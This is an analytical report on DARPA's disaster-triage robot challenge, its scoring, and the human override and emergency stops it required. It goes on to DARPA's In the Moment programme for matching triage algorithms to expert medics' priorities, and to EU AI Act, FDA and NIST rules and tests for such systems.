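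The medics entered at minute 10 regardless of when the drones finished, so faster triage before then earned a lot of points without getting a medic to any casualty sooner. If the drones classified everyone correctly at minute 2 instead of minute 8, the triage result rose from 7/15 to 13/15. That was worth 10 points, as much as treating half of the dying. An early list still gave the medics time to plan a route, and at a real disaster they might be able to start sooner.

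A team also received 15 extra points if its robots ran without human control at least 60% of the time, the same number it would earn by treating a further 75% of the dying casualties. Suppose eight people are dying and two teams do equally well on everything else. One team's operators drive the robots half the time, and its medics save all eight, which earns 20 points. The other team lets its robots run without human control, and its medics save two, which earns 5 points plus the bonus, also 20. DARPA broke ties on location, triage and evacuation priority, so the six extra survivors would not have broken the tie.

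The bonus applied only to steering, because triage had to be autonomous anyway. DARPA had good reasons to want robots that steer themselves. Under manual control each machine needs its own operator, and six people can't drive ten machines. The evacuation robots in Ukraine show how many people a single remotely driven vehicle can keep busy. But if self-steering helps medics treat more people, the score rises without a bonus. A separate bonus rewards autonomy even when it doesn't help, and gives an operator a reason to leave a robot stuck behind a wall when taking the controls would push the team below 60%.

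The bonus may not have changed the finalists' order. All of them had met the same 60% standard in the single tests, and if they all met it again, each received the 15 points.

### The championship

RoboScout won the grand prize and DART took $500,000 as runner-up. According to Violante, RoboScout used custom-built drones and three Spot robot dogs to search the open-air market with its 54 casualties. DARPA's list of winners includes no scores for the run, so it doesn't show how close the result was.

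The same list describes the grand prize as being for "most lives saved" in the runs with medics, but treated casualties made up only 20% of the score. Evacuation seats, which DARPA also regarded as a measure of lives saved, made up another 15%. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether RoboScout's medics treated more people than DART's.

DART had won three of the four single tests, including the one for finding people, so its defeat suggests that good components are not enough. RoboScout had clinicians on the team from early on. University of Maryland's *RoboScout DTC* lists Sarah Murthi, who does research on trauma surgery, and Bruce Lynch, who directs an air force centre for trauma skills. The team also staged its own mass-casualty scenes before each competition because, its leader Derek Paley said in 2025, "there are a million ways for a complex system like this to break". This preparation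 may explain the win, but so may chance, since each finalist had only one run and one drone happened to fly past the right basement window.

A bigger gap is that the scoring did not compare the results with those of medics working alone, so it could rank one team's system above another's even if neither helped. DARPA could have tested whether the systems helped by sending medics through the same course at minute 10 with a phone that showed only a map, and counting how many of the dying they reached.

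### Who could overrule whom

| Person | Could do | Could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Team operator | Watch the triage reports, take over the steering, stop a robot | Confirm or reject a triage category, mark a casualty on an image, send a report by hand |
| Medic | Choose whom to visit and treat, and send corrections if the team's system accepted them | Rely on the system to accept a correction |
| DARPA official | Stop the ground robots, end the run | Change a team's triage reports |

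DARPA marked off a zone of about 1.2 metres around the base station. A clock for human control started whenever a supervisor stepped into the zone, and each visit counted as at least one second. In the championship, people at the launch area and people at the base station could talk to each other only by monitored radio, and describing a casualty over the radio meant disqualification from the run.

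The ban makes sense for a contest, because if an operator could correct a category, DARPA would be measuring the operator's eyesight along with the software. At a real disaster, it would rule out useful help. The best program in the Pennsylvania team's comparison recognised severe bleeding about half the time, and a nurse looking at the same photograph might well do better. The nurse could spend ten seconds on each of 54 casualties and finish in nine minutes, before the medics in DARPA's scenario had entered.

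Remote reviewers would not catch everything. Searchers at the World Trade Center overlooked human remains in a robot's video. Reviewers should therefore be able to add a casualty or raise a priority based on a photograph, but should not lower a priority based on a photograph alone.

DARPA treated the medics as part of the system and allowed, but did not require, teams to let medics update it. A team could have entered a system that kept listing a casualty as urgent after a medic had treated them, and that therefore sent the next medic to the same person.

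### Stopping a robot

People could always stop a machine that moved dangerously. DARPA required three kinds of emergency stop.

| Stop | Who controls it | What it does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's wireless stop | The team | Ground robots halt; drones hover or fly back to the launch area | 30 seconds for a ground robot, 60 seconds to halt everything in range |
| DARPA's wireless stop | DARPA staff | Ground robots pause with the power on; optional for drones | None given |
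| Red button on the machine | Anyone next to it | The machine stays still until somebody twists the button to release it | 5 seconds |

Each stop makes up for a weakness in another. The team's stop works only if the team notices the problem and has a working link, so DARPA kept its own transmitter. DARPA's stop leaves the power on because a robot dog would fall over without it, perhaps onto someone. The button works even when every radio link has failed, but somebody has to get close enough to press it. Only machines over 10 kg needed a button, and DARPA limited drones to 9 kg, so drones didn't need one.

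None of these stops can prevent a sudden collision. A ground robot at DARPA's top speed of 5 metres a second covers the two-metre safety distance in 0.4 seconds, before a person could react. The robot therefore has to keep its distance on its own, and the stops are for halting a robot that is already malfunctioning.

A drone that loses its radio link usually flies back to where it took off. Inside a building it would probably hit a wall or ceiling on the way, so DARPA advised teams to make small indoor drones land where they were. Teams could not relaunch a drone that had landed on the course, so one lost signal could end its part in the search.

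A robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a triage label it has already sent can still do harm. If a robot labels a man non-urgent and then freezes, the label stays on the medics' phones while he gets worse, and an emergency stop doesn't remove it.

### Believing the phone too much or too little

A medic with a triage display can trust it too much and follow wrong advice, which psychologists call automation bias, or can ignore correct advice. DARPA's score measured neither mistake, although both affect how many people the medics treat in time.

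How much they matter is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a machine sorts people correctly into urgent and non-urgent 80% of the time, a medic working alone is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 casualties:

| | Medic alone would be right | Medic alone would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 60 | 20 |
| Machine wrong | 15 | 5 |

The medic and the machine disagree about 35 people. The pair gets 80 right if the medic always accepts the machine's answer, which is the machine's own score, 75 if the medic never does, which is the medic's own score, and something in between if the medic accepts it at random. The pair can beat the machine only if the medic can tell when it is wrong. If the medic accepts the machine's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where only the machine is right, and in 6 of the 15 where only the medic is right, the pair gets those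 18 and the other 9 right. Adding the 60 cases that both get right brings the total to 87.

The worst possible result is 60, lower than the medic or the machine would get alone. Giving a good medic a good machine can therefore make the result worse, and measuring the machine's accuracy alone will not reveal this. An experiment has to report both kinds of mistake, here 6 of 15 and 2 of 20. In a drill, researchers could plant some wrong labels among the right ones and see whether medics notice. They should tell the medics that some labels may be wrong, but not which ones.

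DARPA already had some of the data such a study needs. It tracked where the medics went and when each report came in, so an analyst could work out how often medics went to the person at the top of the list. The tracks would not show why a medic walked past someone, so researchers would have to ask the medics.

Time pressure makes some reliance on the robots unavoidable. Sorting with START takes up to a minute per casualty, so 54 casualties need up to 54 minutes, not counting walking or treatment. Two medics who enter a 30-minute run at minute 10 have 40 minutes between them, so they can't check everybody. A study should therefore also record how long dying casualties wait for treatment and how much attention the medics give the phone. A display that slightly improves every decision could still lead to more deaths if the medics keep stopping to read it.

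The table also covers only people the medic sees, so it leaves out those wrongly labelled non-urgent whom nobody visits. Random checks would miss most of them. If 4 of 40 non-urgent labels are wrong, checking eight people at random finds, on average, fewer than one of the errors. It would be quicker for a robot to repeat SALT's commands to walk or wave every few minutes and send a medic to anyone who has stopped responding.

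Trust may also depend on whether the program reasons as the medic does, which DARPA's In the Moment programme set out to test.

### When the machine should give way

When a medic and a robot disagree, the simplest rule is that the medic's judgment always prevails. This works when the medic is beside the casualty, but it fails in some ordinary situations.

Suppose a camera has raised the probability that a man is bleeding severely to 67%, as in the earlier blood-detector example, but a medic examines him and finds no severe bleeding. If such examinations are right 95% of the time, whether or not the person is bleeding severely, the probability falls to just under the 10% threshold for an urgent label, so the machine should accept the medic's finding.

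A glance from across the street is weaker evidence than an examination. Suppose medics who only glance miss 30% of severe bleeds and wrongly report 10% of other people as bleeding. If a medic then reports no bleeding, the probability that the man is bleeding severely falls only to 40%, and he should stay on the urgent list. A medic of any rank or confidence should therefore have to examine the man before overriding the machine to lower his priority. The phone's position shows roughly whether the medic has been near him, and one tap could record that an examination took place. Raising a priority should need no proof of examination, because a mistake would lead only to an unnecessary trip.

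When a medic doesn't respond to an alert, the software can't tell whether they rejected it or are busy treating someone, so it should leave the label alone and alert the other medic. It should do this quickly if the alert concerns bleeding, given DARPA's five-minute limit. However, if 12 urgent casualties each trigger one reminder a minute, two medics will get six a minute each and will soon mute their phones. So only the highest-ranked casualty without a medic should trigger a reminder, while a robot rechecks the rest.

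When the link is lost, the display should keep the last known labels and show how old they are. DARPA's definitions suggest a time limit for the "non-urgent" label, which means that the person should survive at least 25 minutes untreated. After 25 minutes without a new observation, the label no longer supports any prediction, so the display should change it to "unknown, check again" well before then. An urgent label should stay until somebody has examined the person.

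If the medic's phone loses contact instead, the other medic won't know whom the first has treated. Tying an ordinary coloured tag to the casualty mostly solves this problem without a network. A robot that has lost its link can still call out to a medic within earshot.

When two medics give a casualty different priorities, using the more urgent one is usually safe but sometimes wastes a trip. For example, one medic marks a woman with a severed leg artery as urgent, and another then puts on a tourniquet and marks her as able to wait. Both were right when they looked, and the later category should stand because the treatment explains the change. The software can apply this rule only if medics record what they did as well as the category. If nothing explains the difference, the higher priority should stand until the two medics have spoken.

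The machine's label should not break the tie. One of the medics may have copied that label from the phone, so using both labels could count the same camera image twice.

**When a casualty worsens after a medic has assessed them**, always deferring to the medic can be fatal. At Memorial, nobody seems to have updated the triage numbers when circumstances changed. If a robot sees a man stop answering ten minutes after a medic called him stable, it has newer information than the medic. It should raise his priority at once and give the reason, such as "stopped responding, two minutes ago".

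If priorities can only go up, mistaken increases accumulate. If a robot repeatedly passes 40 non-urgent people and wrongly raises 5% of the remaining non-urgent labels each time, about nine of the 40 will be labelled urgent after five passes. Those nine then compete for care with people who are dying. The software should therefore be allowed to cancel its own increase when a clearer view contradicts it, which returns the patient to the priority the medic assigned. A medic would have to examine the patient again to lower the priority further.

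## In the Moment: algorithms matched to a chosen medic's judgment

A medic and a triage machine may disagree because one has misread an injury or because their priorities differ. In 2022 DARPA started In the Moment, a programme about differences in priorities. Its researchers give an algorithm the priorities of a chosen medic, or a group of respected medics, and test whether this makes people more willing to leave decisions to it. DARPA kept sensors and robots out of the programme, so the researchers give the algorithm a description of each casualty.

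### When experts disagree

DARPA's triage contest compared every answer with a reference standard. For some choices, nobody can write such a standard because trained people disagree about what is right. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) gives the example of two experienced military leaders who make different decisions in the same situation. Good medics can also disagree about whether to finish work on one patient or look for others.

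*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gives some idea of how much doctors' priorities vary. Twenty-five physicians answered 50 cases in which four values conflicted: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Eleven clearly gave the values unequal weight. The other 14 physicians' answers were consistent with equal weights, which may mean that they weigh the values equally or that 50 answers are too few to reveal a difference.

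Developers normally train and approve a system by comparing its output with known right answers. In its 2022 call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*, DARPA sought to base trust instead on whether an algorithm has the same tendencies as people whom the armed forces already trust with difficult decisions. It defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate such a decision to the algorithm.

DARPA imagined giving soldiers with little medical training the judgment of a group of highly experienced medics. It also imagined matching an algorithm to the judgment of the head of a combat hospital, who would let it run without anyone checking each decision. Self-driving car makers build the same trade-offs into every car, but DARPA thought this would not suit the military, where a commander's priorities can change during an operation.

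### From dilemmas to an alignment score

The method has five steps.

1. Researchers give a person a series of dilemmas, called probes, usually with a few fixed options.
2. From the answers, they estimate the person's decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how someone makes hard choices.
3. They steer an algorithm towards the same attributes.
4. The algorithm answers dilemmas too, and the researchers calculate an alignment score, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match.
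5. People look at decisions by several unnamed decision-makers and report how far they trust each one, or which they would delegate to.

The programme's evaluation team, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four attributes for triage.

| Attribute | What a medic with a high value tends to do |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Favour patients who are not to blame for the situation |
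| Affiliation focus | Favour patients from the medic's own military unit |
| Personal safety | Put the medic's own safety first when there is danger |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of staying with current patients |

Personal safety is an awkward tendency to copy, because a program that tells medics where to go doesn't share their danger.

Another team in the programme measured how strongly people favour saving the most lives, and how much weight they give to patients' quality of life after treatment. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) report that they first calculated the match using a single number for each tendency. Alignment scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5, even for decisions designed to match perfectly, so they switched to a probability distribution, which also records how much a person's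 choices vary.

To compare two distributions, Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For distributions *P* and *Q*, with average *M*:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = H(*M*) − ½ H(*P*) − ½ H(*Q*)

H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. In bits, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible results, and the divergence then never exceeds 1. Subtracting the divergence from 1 is a simple way to get a score on DARPA's scale.

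Suppose a medic chooses the option that saves more people in 8 of 10 dilemmas, while one program does so in 6 and another in only 2. The divergences are 0.03 and 0.28, so the scores are 0.97 and 0.72. The second program has the opposite tendency to the medic's and still gets 0.72, so a score means little without knowing what a bad match would get. A third program that saved more people in 8 of 10 would score a perfect 1 but could disagree with the medic on as many as four dilemmas, because the score compares how often each makes that choice, not whether they make it in the same dilemmas.

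The estimates of people's habits are also rough. Cohn and colleagues thought they needed 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but used far fewer. If a medic chooses the larger group in four of six dilemmas, the true rate at which they favor larger groups could plausibly be from 22% to 96%.

### The thief and the person who tried to stop him

*ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates steering with a dilemma about two injured people, a thief and someone who tried to stop him. Without steering, the program treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. When steered towards high moral desert, which is much the same as merit focus, it treats the other person first and gives "moral merit" as the reason.

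The simplest way to steer a language model is to describe the attribute in its instructions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tried this on 62 written triage dilemmas, using six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. For each, they wrote one set of instructions for a high value and one for a low value.

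They then added a weighted vote. The model answers five times under the high instructions and five times under the low ones. If the target is high, each answer under the high instructions adds a vote to the option chosen, and each answer under the low instructions subtracts one from the option chosen.

Suppose that in the thief dilemma the model still chooses the thief three times and the other person twice under the high-desert instructions, but chooses the thief all five times under the low-desert instructions. The thief gets 3 − 5 = −2 votes and the other person gets 2 − 0 = 2, so the program treats the other person first. A simple majority under the high-desert instructions would have chosen the thief. The subtraction removes the model's default preference and leaves only the effect of the instructions.

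The results depended heavily on the model. The percentages show how often it chose the option that fitted the target.

| Model and method | High target | Low target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B), no steering | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Llama 2 (13B), instructions | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Llama 2 (13B), instructions and weighted vote | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Falcon (7B), no steering | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| Falcon (7B), instructions | 58.3% | 38.6% |
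| Falcon (7B), instructions and weighted vote | 46.5% | 48.9% |

Steering worked well for Llama 2 and hardly at all for Falcon. Both are small, old models, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But the dilemmas were easy to interpret, because cognitive scientists wrote them so that people could immediately see which option matched which attribute, and most tested one attribute at a time.

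In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the final choice from the model to a formula. Given five similar examples, the model scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1. The formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. They tested this on moral questions from an internet forum and on chatbot answers. Their employer, Kitware, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that it used the same approach for military triage.

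In the thief dilemma, for example, both medics might score 0.8 on protocol focus, while Medic 1 scores 0.2 on moral desert and Medic 2 scores 0.8. These scores are invented.

| Option | Moral desert | Protocol focus | Distance from Medic 1 | Distance from Medic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Treat the other person first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

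The program matched to Medic 1 treats the thief first, while the program matched to Medic 2 treats the other person first. The choice changes at a moral desert value of 0.65, so medics who score 0.6 and 0.7 would get programs that make opposite choices, even though a few probes can't distinguish the two medics.

In *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, Molineaux, Weber and colleagues describe another system, which makes its choices by reasoning from stored cases instead of relying on a language model. Cohn and colleagues say the program looks for an earlier decision about a similar patient by a decision-maker with a similar profile, and adapts it. It also simulates how the patient's condition may develop. A medic can look up the earlier case, which is easier to check than a language model's explanation.

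Some profiles may be harder to copy than others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found that language models expressed care and concern for others more faithfully than power, status or achievement. If the same applies to triage, a medic who puts personal safety first might get a program that takes more risks than the medic would.

### Do people delegate to the closer match?

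DARPA wanted triage professionals to prefer the matched algorithm to an unmatched one in 60% of comparisons in the first phase and 85% in the second (80% in another passage of the same call). It based these targets on studies of how nurses perform at triage. The professionals were not to know whether a decision came from a person or a program.

In an early trial, Cohn and colleagues showed decisions to 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. The alignment score did not significantly predict which decision-makers they trusted. The researchers attributed this to unclear scenarios and the small number of probes, about 12 per attribute. In their next study, they added a score for how badly hurt each casualty was and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. In that study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the attribute about saving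 lives, but not for the one about quality of life.

Cohn and colleagues then re-estimated the attributes by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger group. With the new estimates, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. They introduced this method after seeing the disappointing result, so it needs a test on new participants.

McVay and colleagues provide better evidence, using different participants and attributes. They recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. They measured each person's attributes, then chose the closest and most distant matches from the available target profiles. Each participant then rated decisions made by a program steered to the closest profile, one steered to the most distant, and one that was not steered.

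Participants trusted a program more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, so alignment explained only about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between the matched program and the unsteered one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time, which was DARPA's target for the second phase.

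The participants in that comparison had to pick one of the two programs. A medic at a real scene can also decide alone, or check the program's answer first. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) gave people these options in other tasks. In 392 trials, they delegated fully 12% of the time, checked the answer 59% and refused help 29%. Even when they trusted the system highly, they kept control in 79% of trials. The 85% figure therefore shows which program medics prefer, but not how often they would let it decide.

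Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a simpler test on 263 civilians with no triage training. Each participant made triage choices and then saw a supposed decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87, although the correlations were again weak, at 0.15 for participants from Reddit and 0.22 for those from Amazon's MTurk. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the program, but the difference they report is not statistically significant.

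### The British trials

In October 2025 the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes simulated mass-casualty events. The researchers looked at merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and quantity of life. One question was whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first.

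Researchers profiled each participant using decisions the participant made at a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't. Participants reviewed the medic's answers and decided whether they trusted the medic enough to delegate. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

Hiding the AI keeps participants' opinions of machines from affecting their ratings, so any difference is more likely to come from the priorities. But medics in a real deployment would know about the AI. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people delegated more readily to AI. A trial that conceals the AI cannot show which reaction a field unit would have, so Dstl would need a further trial in which participants know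 about it from the start.

Dstl's account, published in March 2026, does not include results or the number of participants. Dstl expects that greater willingness to delegate will get more people triaged and treated quickly, but the trial as described measured trust, not speed or survival.

### The turn to cybersecurity

In 2023, DARPA still planned to study triage by small military units first and mass-casualty triage second (*Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts*). But according to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 turned to cybersecurity, where a defender may have to choose between keeping data secret and keeping a system running.

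Neither DARPA nor Kitware explains the change in its account of the programme. One likely reason is that DARPA wants general results. One of the four goals of *In the Moment* is a theory that predicts decisions and delegation across domains, and tests on triage alone could not support such a theory. In the 2022 call, DARPA had also favoured methods that would work outside triage. Kitware presents the move as building on the success of the first phase, so there is no sign that DARPA gave up on triage because the work had failed.

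The change leaves a gap for anyone who wants to use this method after a disaster. Search or stay is a mass-casualty choice, and the British trials simulated mass-casualty events, but McVay and colleagues' participants judged a small set of decisions. Ranking 54 casualties while their conditions change is a much bigger task, and small differences in priorities could add up across the scene.

### What matching has in its favour

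An algorithm has priorities even when no one has chosen a profile for it. Before steering, Falcon chose the high-attribute option about 61% of the time. If the developer doesn't choose the priorities, medics will have to discover them during an emergency.

People can also examine a written profile beforehand, as they could any written triage rule. In Adams and colleagues' method, they can see how the model scored each option and which score decided the result. A hospital that knows its program has a high search-or-stay value can expect it to send medics away from patients early, and can arrange for someone to stay.

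Matching also makes an algorithm's choices easier for a commander to defend, because they reflect considered priorities instead of being built in by a distant company. DARPA thinks the commander of a combat hospital would probably be responsible for those choices as well as the staff's.

### Willingness to delegate and better care

Medics may delegate more readily to a program that makes the same mistakes they do. In Smith and colleagues' test, agreement raised trust among people without medical training, who had little basis for judging whether the care was good. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) shows that medical training doesn't remove the problem, since physicians also sometimes relied on an AI's wrong answers.

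Suppose the thief has a 70% chance of survival if treated first and 40% if treated second, while the person who tried to stop him has a 95% chance if treated first and 90% if treated second. Treating the thief first gives 0.70 + 0.90 = 1.60 expected survivors, and treating the other person first gives 0.95 + 0.40 = 1.35. Medic 2 would prefer the matched program, which would treat the other person first and save about 25 fewer people in a hundred such cases.

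Medic 2 might reply that survival is not all that matters, and DARPA designed the programme for such disagreements. But the medic should at least know how their choices affect survival. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that someone deciding whether to delegate to an agent should consider how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take, as well as its values. For example, a program with exactly the same priorities as a medic may still fail to detect that the thief is bleeding internally.

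DARPA's researchers do not claim that matching can replace medical skill. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence", which assumes that the program is already competent, but their trust and delegation results don't test this. Kitware already generates simulated patients with changing vital signs, so an evaluator could have each program treat the same patients and report expected survivors alongside the delegation rate.

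### Whose profile?

With matched algorithms, a casualty's chances would depend partly on whose profile the unit had loaded. Given the same injuries and staff, the thief would go first in a hospital that used Medic 1's profile and second in one that used Medic 2's.

Human medics' priorities differ too, but each medic affects only the patients within reach. DARPA envisaged applying a trusted group's judgment across the entire force. For the programme's own tests, it expected a reference group of perhaps three to five people. If such a small group had an unusual view about when to leave a patient, every unit with the software would apply that view.

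DARPA's answer is to choose the experts carefully from people who already make critical decisions, and to preserve their differences instead of forcing a consensus. That should keep incompetent people from serving as models, but it doesn't settle which of two competent experts a unit should follow. In a hospital, the responsible commander is a reasonable choice, since patients there already depend on that person's decisions. But after a civilian disaster, several agencies work at the same scene, and the residents have no reason to accept one surgeon's view of who deserves treatment.

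Matt Turek, who managed the programme, said in 2023 that he expected both fully automated systems and partly automated ones that humans could overrule. An override protects casualties only if somebody is monitoring the system, but the 2022 call was for algorithms that decide with no person involved, and it excluded approaches that needed one.

### Bias in the profile

An algorithm that faithfully copies a medic's judgment also copies the medic's prejudices. Hu and colleagues define low fairness as, for example, favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status. They steered models towards both high and low fairness to test whether steering worked both ways. Llama 2's 86% for low targets therefore includes dilemmas in which it succeeded by choosing the less fair option.

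Affiliation focus raises the same problem in military triage. A program that accurately copied a surgeon's preference for treating their own unit first would score high on alignment but break the First Geneva Convention's rule that only urgent medical reasons can justify priority in treatment.

Adams and colleagues reply that their method reduces bias because the language model only scores the options and a formula makes the choice. This helps with the model's own biases but doesn't correct a biased target profile. DARPA also included specialists in ethics, law and policy from the start. Their advice matters most when someone decides which attributes a user may adjust. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that any steerable model requires such a decision, which can be subjective or arbitrary.

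Medics can reasonably disagree about the programme's search-or-stay attribute, and a commander could set it within limits published by the medical service. The service should fix affiliation focus and merit focus at zero for everyone, because neither unit membership nor blame is a medical reason. Measuring these two tendencies would still be useful, because the service could learn how strongly its medics show them and adjust their training.

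## What should come before deployment: the EU AI Act, device rules and test evidence

Besides setting a triage robot's priorities and the limits on them, a medical service must comply with the law and decide how much test evidence is enough before it sends the robot to a disaster. The European Union has a specific rule on triage systems, while US regulators would probably treat the same robot as a medical device. Neither specifies how many critical casualties a robot may miss, and showing that it misses few requires testing it on far more casualties than a drill includes.

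### Triage in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of Annex III includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" in this class, along with software that classifies emergency calls or decides the order in which ambulances, firefighters and police are sent out.

The wording is clumsy and, read literally, may cover only software that dispatches triage systems, which makes little sense. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeats the literal reading in one paragraph but later treats the triage systems themselves as high-risk. The draft also says that emergency services may include organisations that do search, rescue and evacuation. Software that chose which casualty an evacuation robot fetched first would therefore probably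 be high-risk, even if it never assigned a triage category. The guidelines are not strictly binding, as *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out, but they will influence regulators.

| System | Probable status |
|---|---|
| A map of casualties' positions and body temperatures, compiled from drones, robots and responders | Exempt |
| Software that sorts casualties into urgent and non-urgent | High-risk |
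| The same software, with a medic confirming every label | High-risk |
| A simulator for training responders | Not on the list |

The map and the simulator are both examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services*. The map is exempt because it passes on facts without evaluating them for triage. Adding a medic to the sorting software does not change its classification, which depends on what the system is for.

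Vital signs are harder to classify. Body temperature counts as a fact in the Commission's example, but a heart rate estimated by radar may be little more accurate than a guess, and a display that lists casualties by heart rate already ranks them. A maker can't gain the exemption by splitting the product into a map and a ranking program meant for use together, since the Commission would assess the two as one system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also requires a maker that claims the exemption to document its reasons and register the system.

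### What the duties would mean for a robot

Access Partnership's *The EU AI Act* lists the main duties for high-risk systems as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency and human oversight. The Act also requires automatic record-keeping.

Under the risk management rules, the maker must identify how the system could harm people and test it against limits chosen beforehand. For a triage robot, this means recording the highest acceptable miss rate before the drill. The data must suit the people and places where the robot will work. A pulse estimator trained mainly on light-skinned people, or a wound detector trained only on stage blood, would be hard to defend.

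The Act's human oversight rules require that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias. DARPA's contest didn't require systems to accept medics' corrections, so a team wanting to sell its system in Europe might have to add this ability.

The record-keeping rules seem too weak for disasters. Organisations that use a high-risk system must generally keep its logs for at least six months. At Memorial Medical Center, the arrests came almost eleven months after the storm and the grand jury's decision a year after that, so a rescue service should keep its logs for years.

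None of these duties applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Software that estimates injuries to decide who gets treated is probably a medical device. If device law also requires an outside body to check it, the 2028 date applies. A maker that isn't sure which date applies should plan for 2027. For the robot's moving parts, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendments leave AI in machinery mostly to machinery law.

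Legislators postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. A maker that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Until those appear, each maker has to argue for itself that its robot is accurate enough.

Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore field a triage robot without meeting any of these duties, although the Geneva Conventions would still limit how the robot ranked the wounded. The exclusion ends when the robot does civilian work. If soldiers took it to help after an earthquake, the Act's preamble would make whoever used it there responsible for compliance. An army that expects to help after disasters should therefore do the civilian tests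 beforehand.

### US device rules

In the United States, the main question is whether the software is a medical device, which would put it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians decide, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exemption. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

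- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals from sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can check the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The statute's first criterion concerns sensors, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A triage robot almost certainly fails it, because the robot's purpose is to turn camera and radar signals into medical findings. It would probably fail the last criterion too, because a medic with 54 casualties has no time to check the basis for each label. So the robot would be a device even if a paramedic approved everything it reported.

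A phone app into which a medic types START findings is harder to classify, because it has no sensors and can show how it reached a result. Much depends on how urgent the decision is. The FDA's 2022 guidance automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 version drops most of that language but keeps it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. Another article in the National Law Review still advises companies to expect device regulation if their software issues time-critical directives.

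In 2018 the FDA allowed Viz.ai to market ContaCT, software that does a kind of triage by checking brain scans for signs of stroke and alerting a specialist. A robot maker would probably follow the same route, De Novo, which is for new devices of low or moderate risk. But hospital staff still read every scan in the usual way, so a patient whose stroke ContaCT misses waits no longer than before. Because a casualty whom a triage robot wrongly labels non-urgent may wait much longer, the FDA might reasonably ask for stronger evidence or place the robot in its highest risk class.

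Makers now have less advice on what that evidence should look like. On 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. The guidance covered whether the software's output has a real link to the medical condition, whether the software processes its inputs correctly, and whether the results are useful in the intended patients. These are still good questions for a triage robot, and tests on actors mostly address the second.

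### Tests for rescue robots

The best-developed tests for rescue robots come from the US standards institute NIST and from ASTM International, which publishes technical standards. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* covers mobility, manipulation, sensors, energy, communications and operator skill. Each test has an apparatus that anyone can rebuild, a procedure for the operator to follow, and a metric. Buyers can therefore compare robots tested in different places and years.

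In *ASTM E2826/E2826M-20* (ASTM International, 2020), for example, an operator drives a robot across a floor of ramps that tilt it forwards, backwards and sideways. *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (Jacoff, 2022) lists 39 tests for ground robots, some still in draft. Some measure how much detail the camera can resolve, how sharp a thermal image is, and how long video and control signals take to arrive. A quarter-second signal delay made the MAUL hard to drive in Ukraine.

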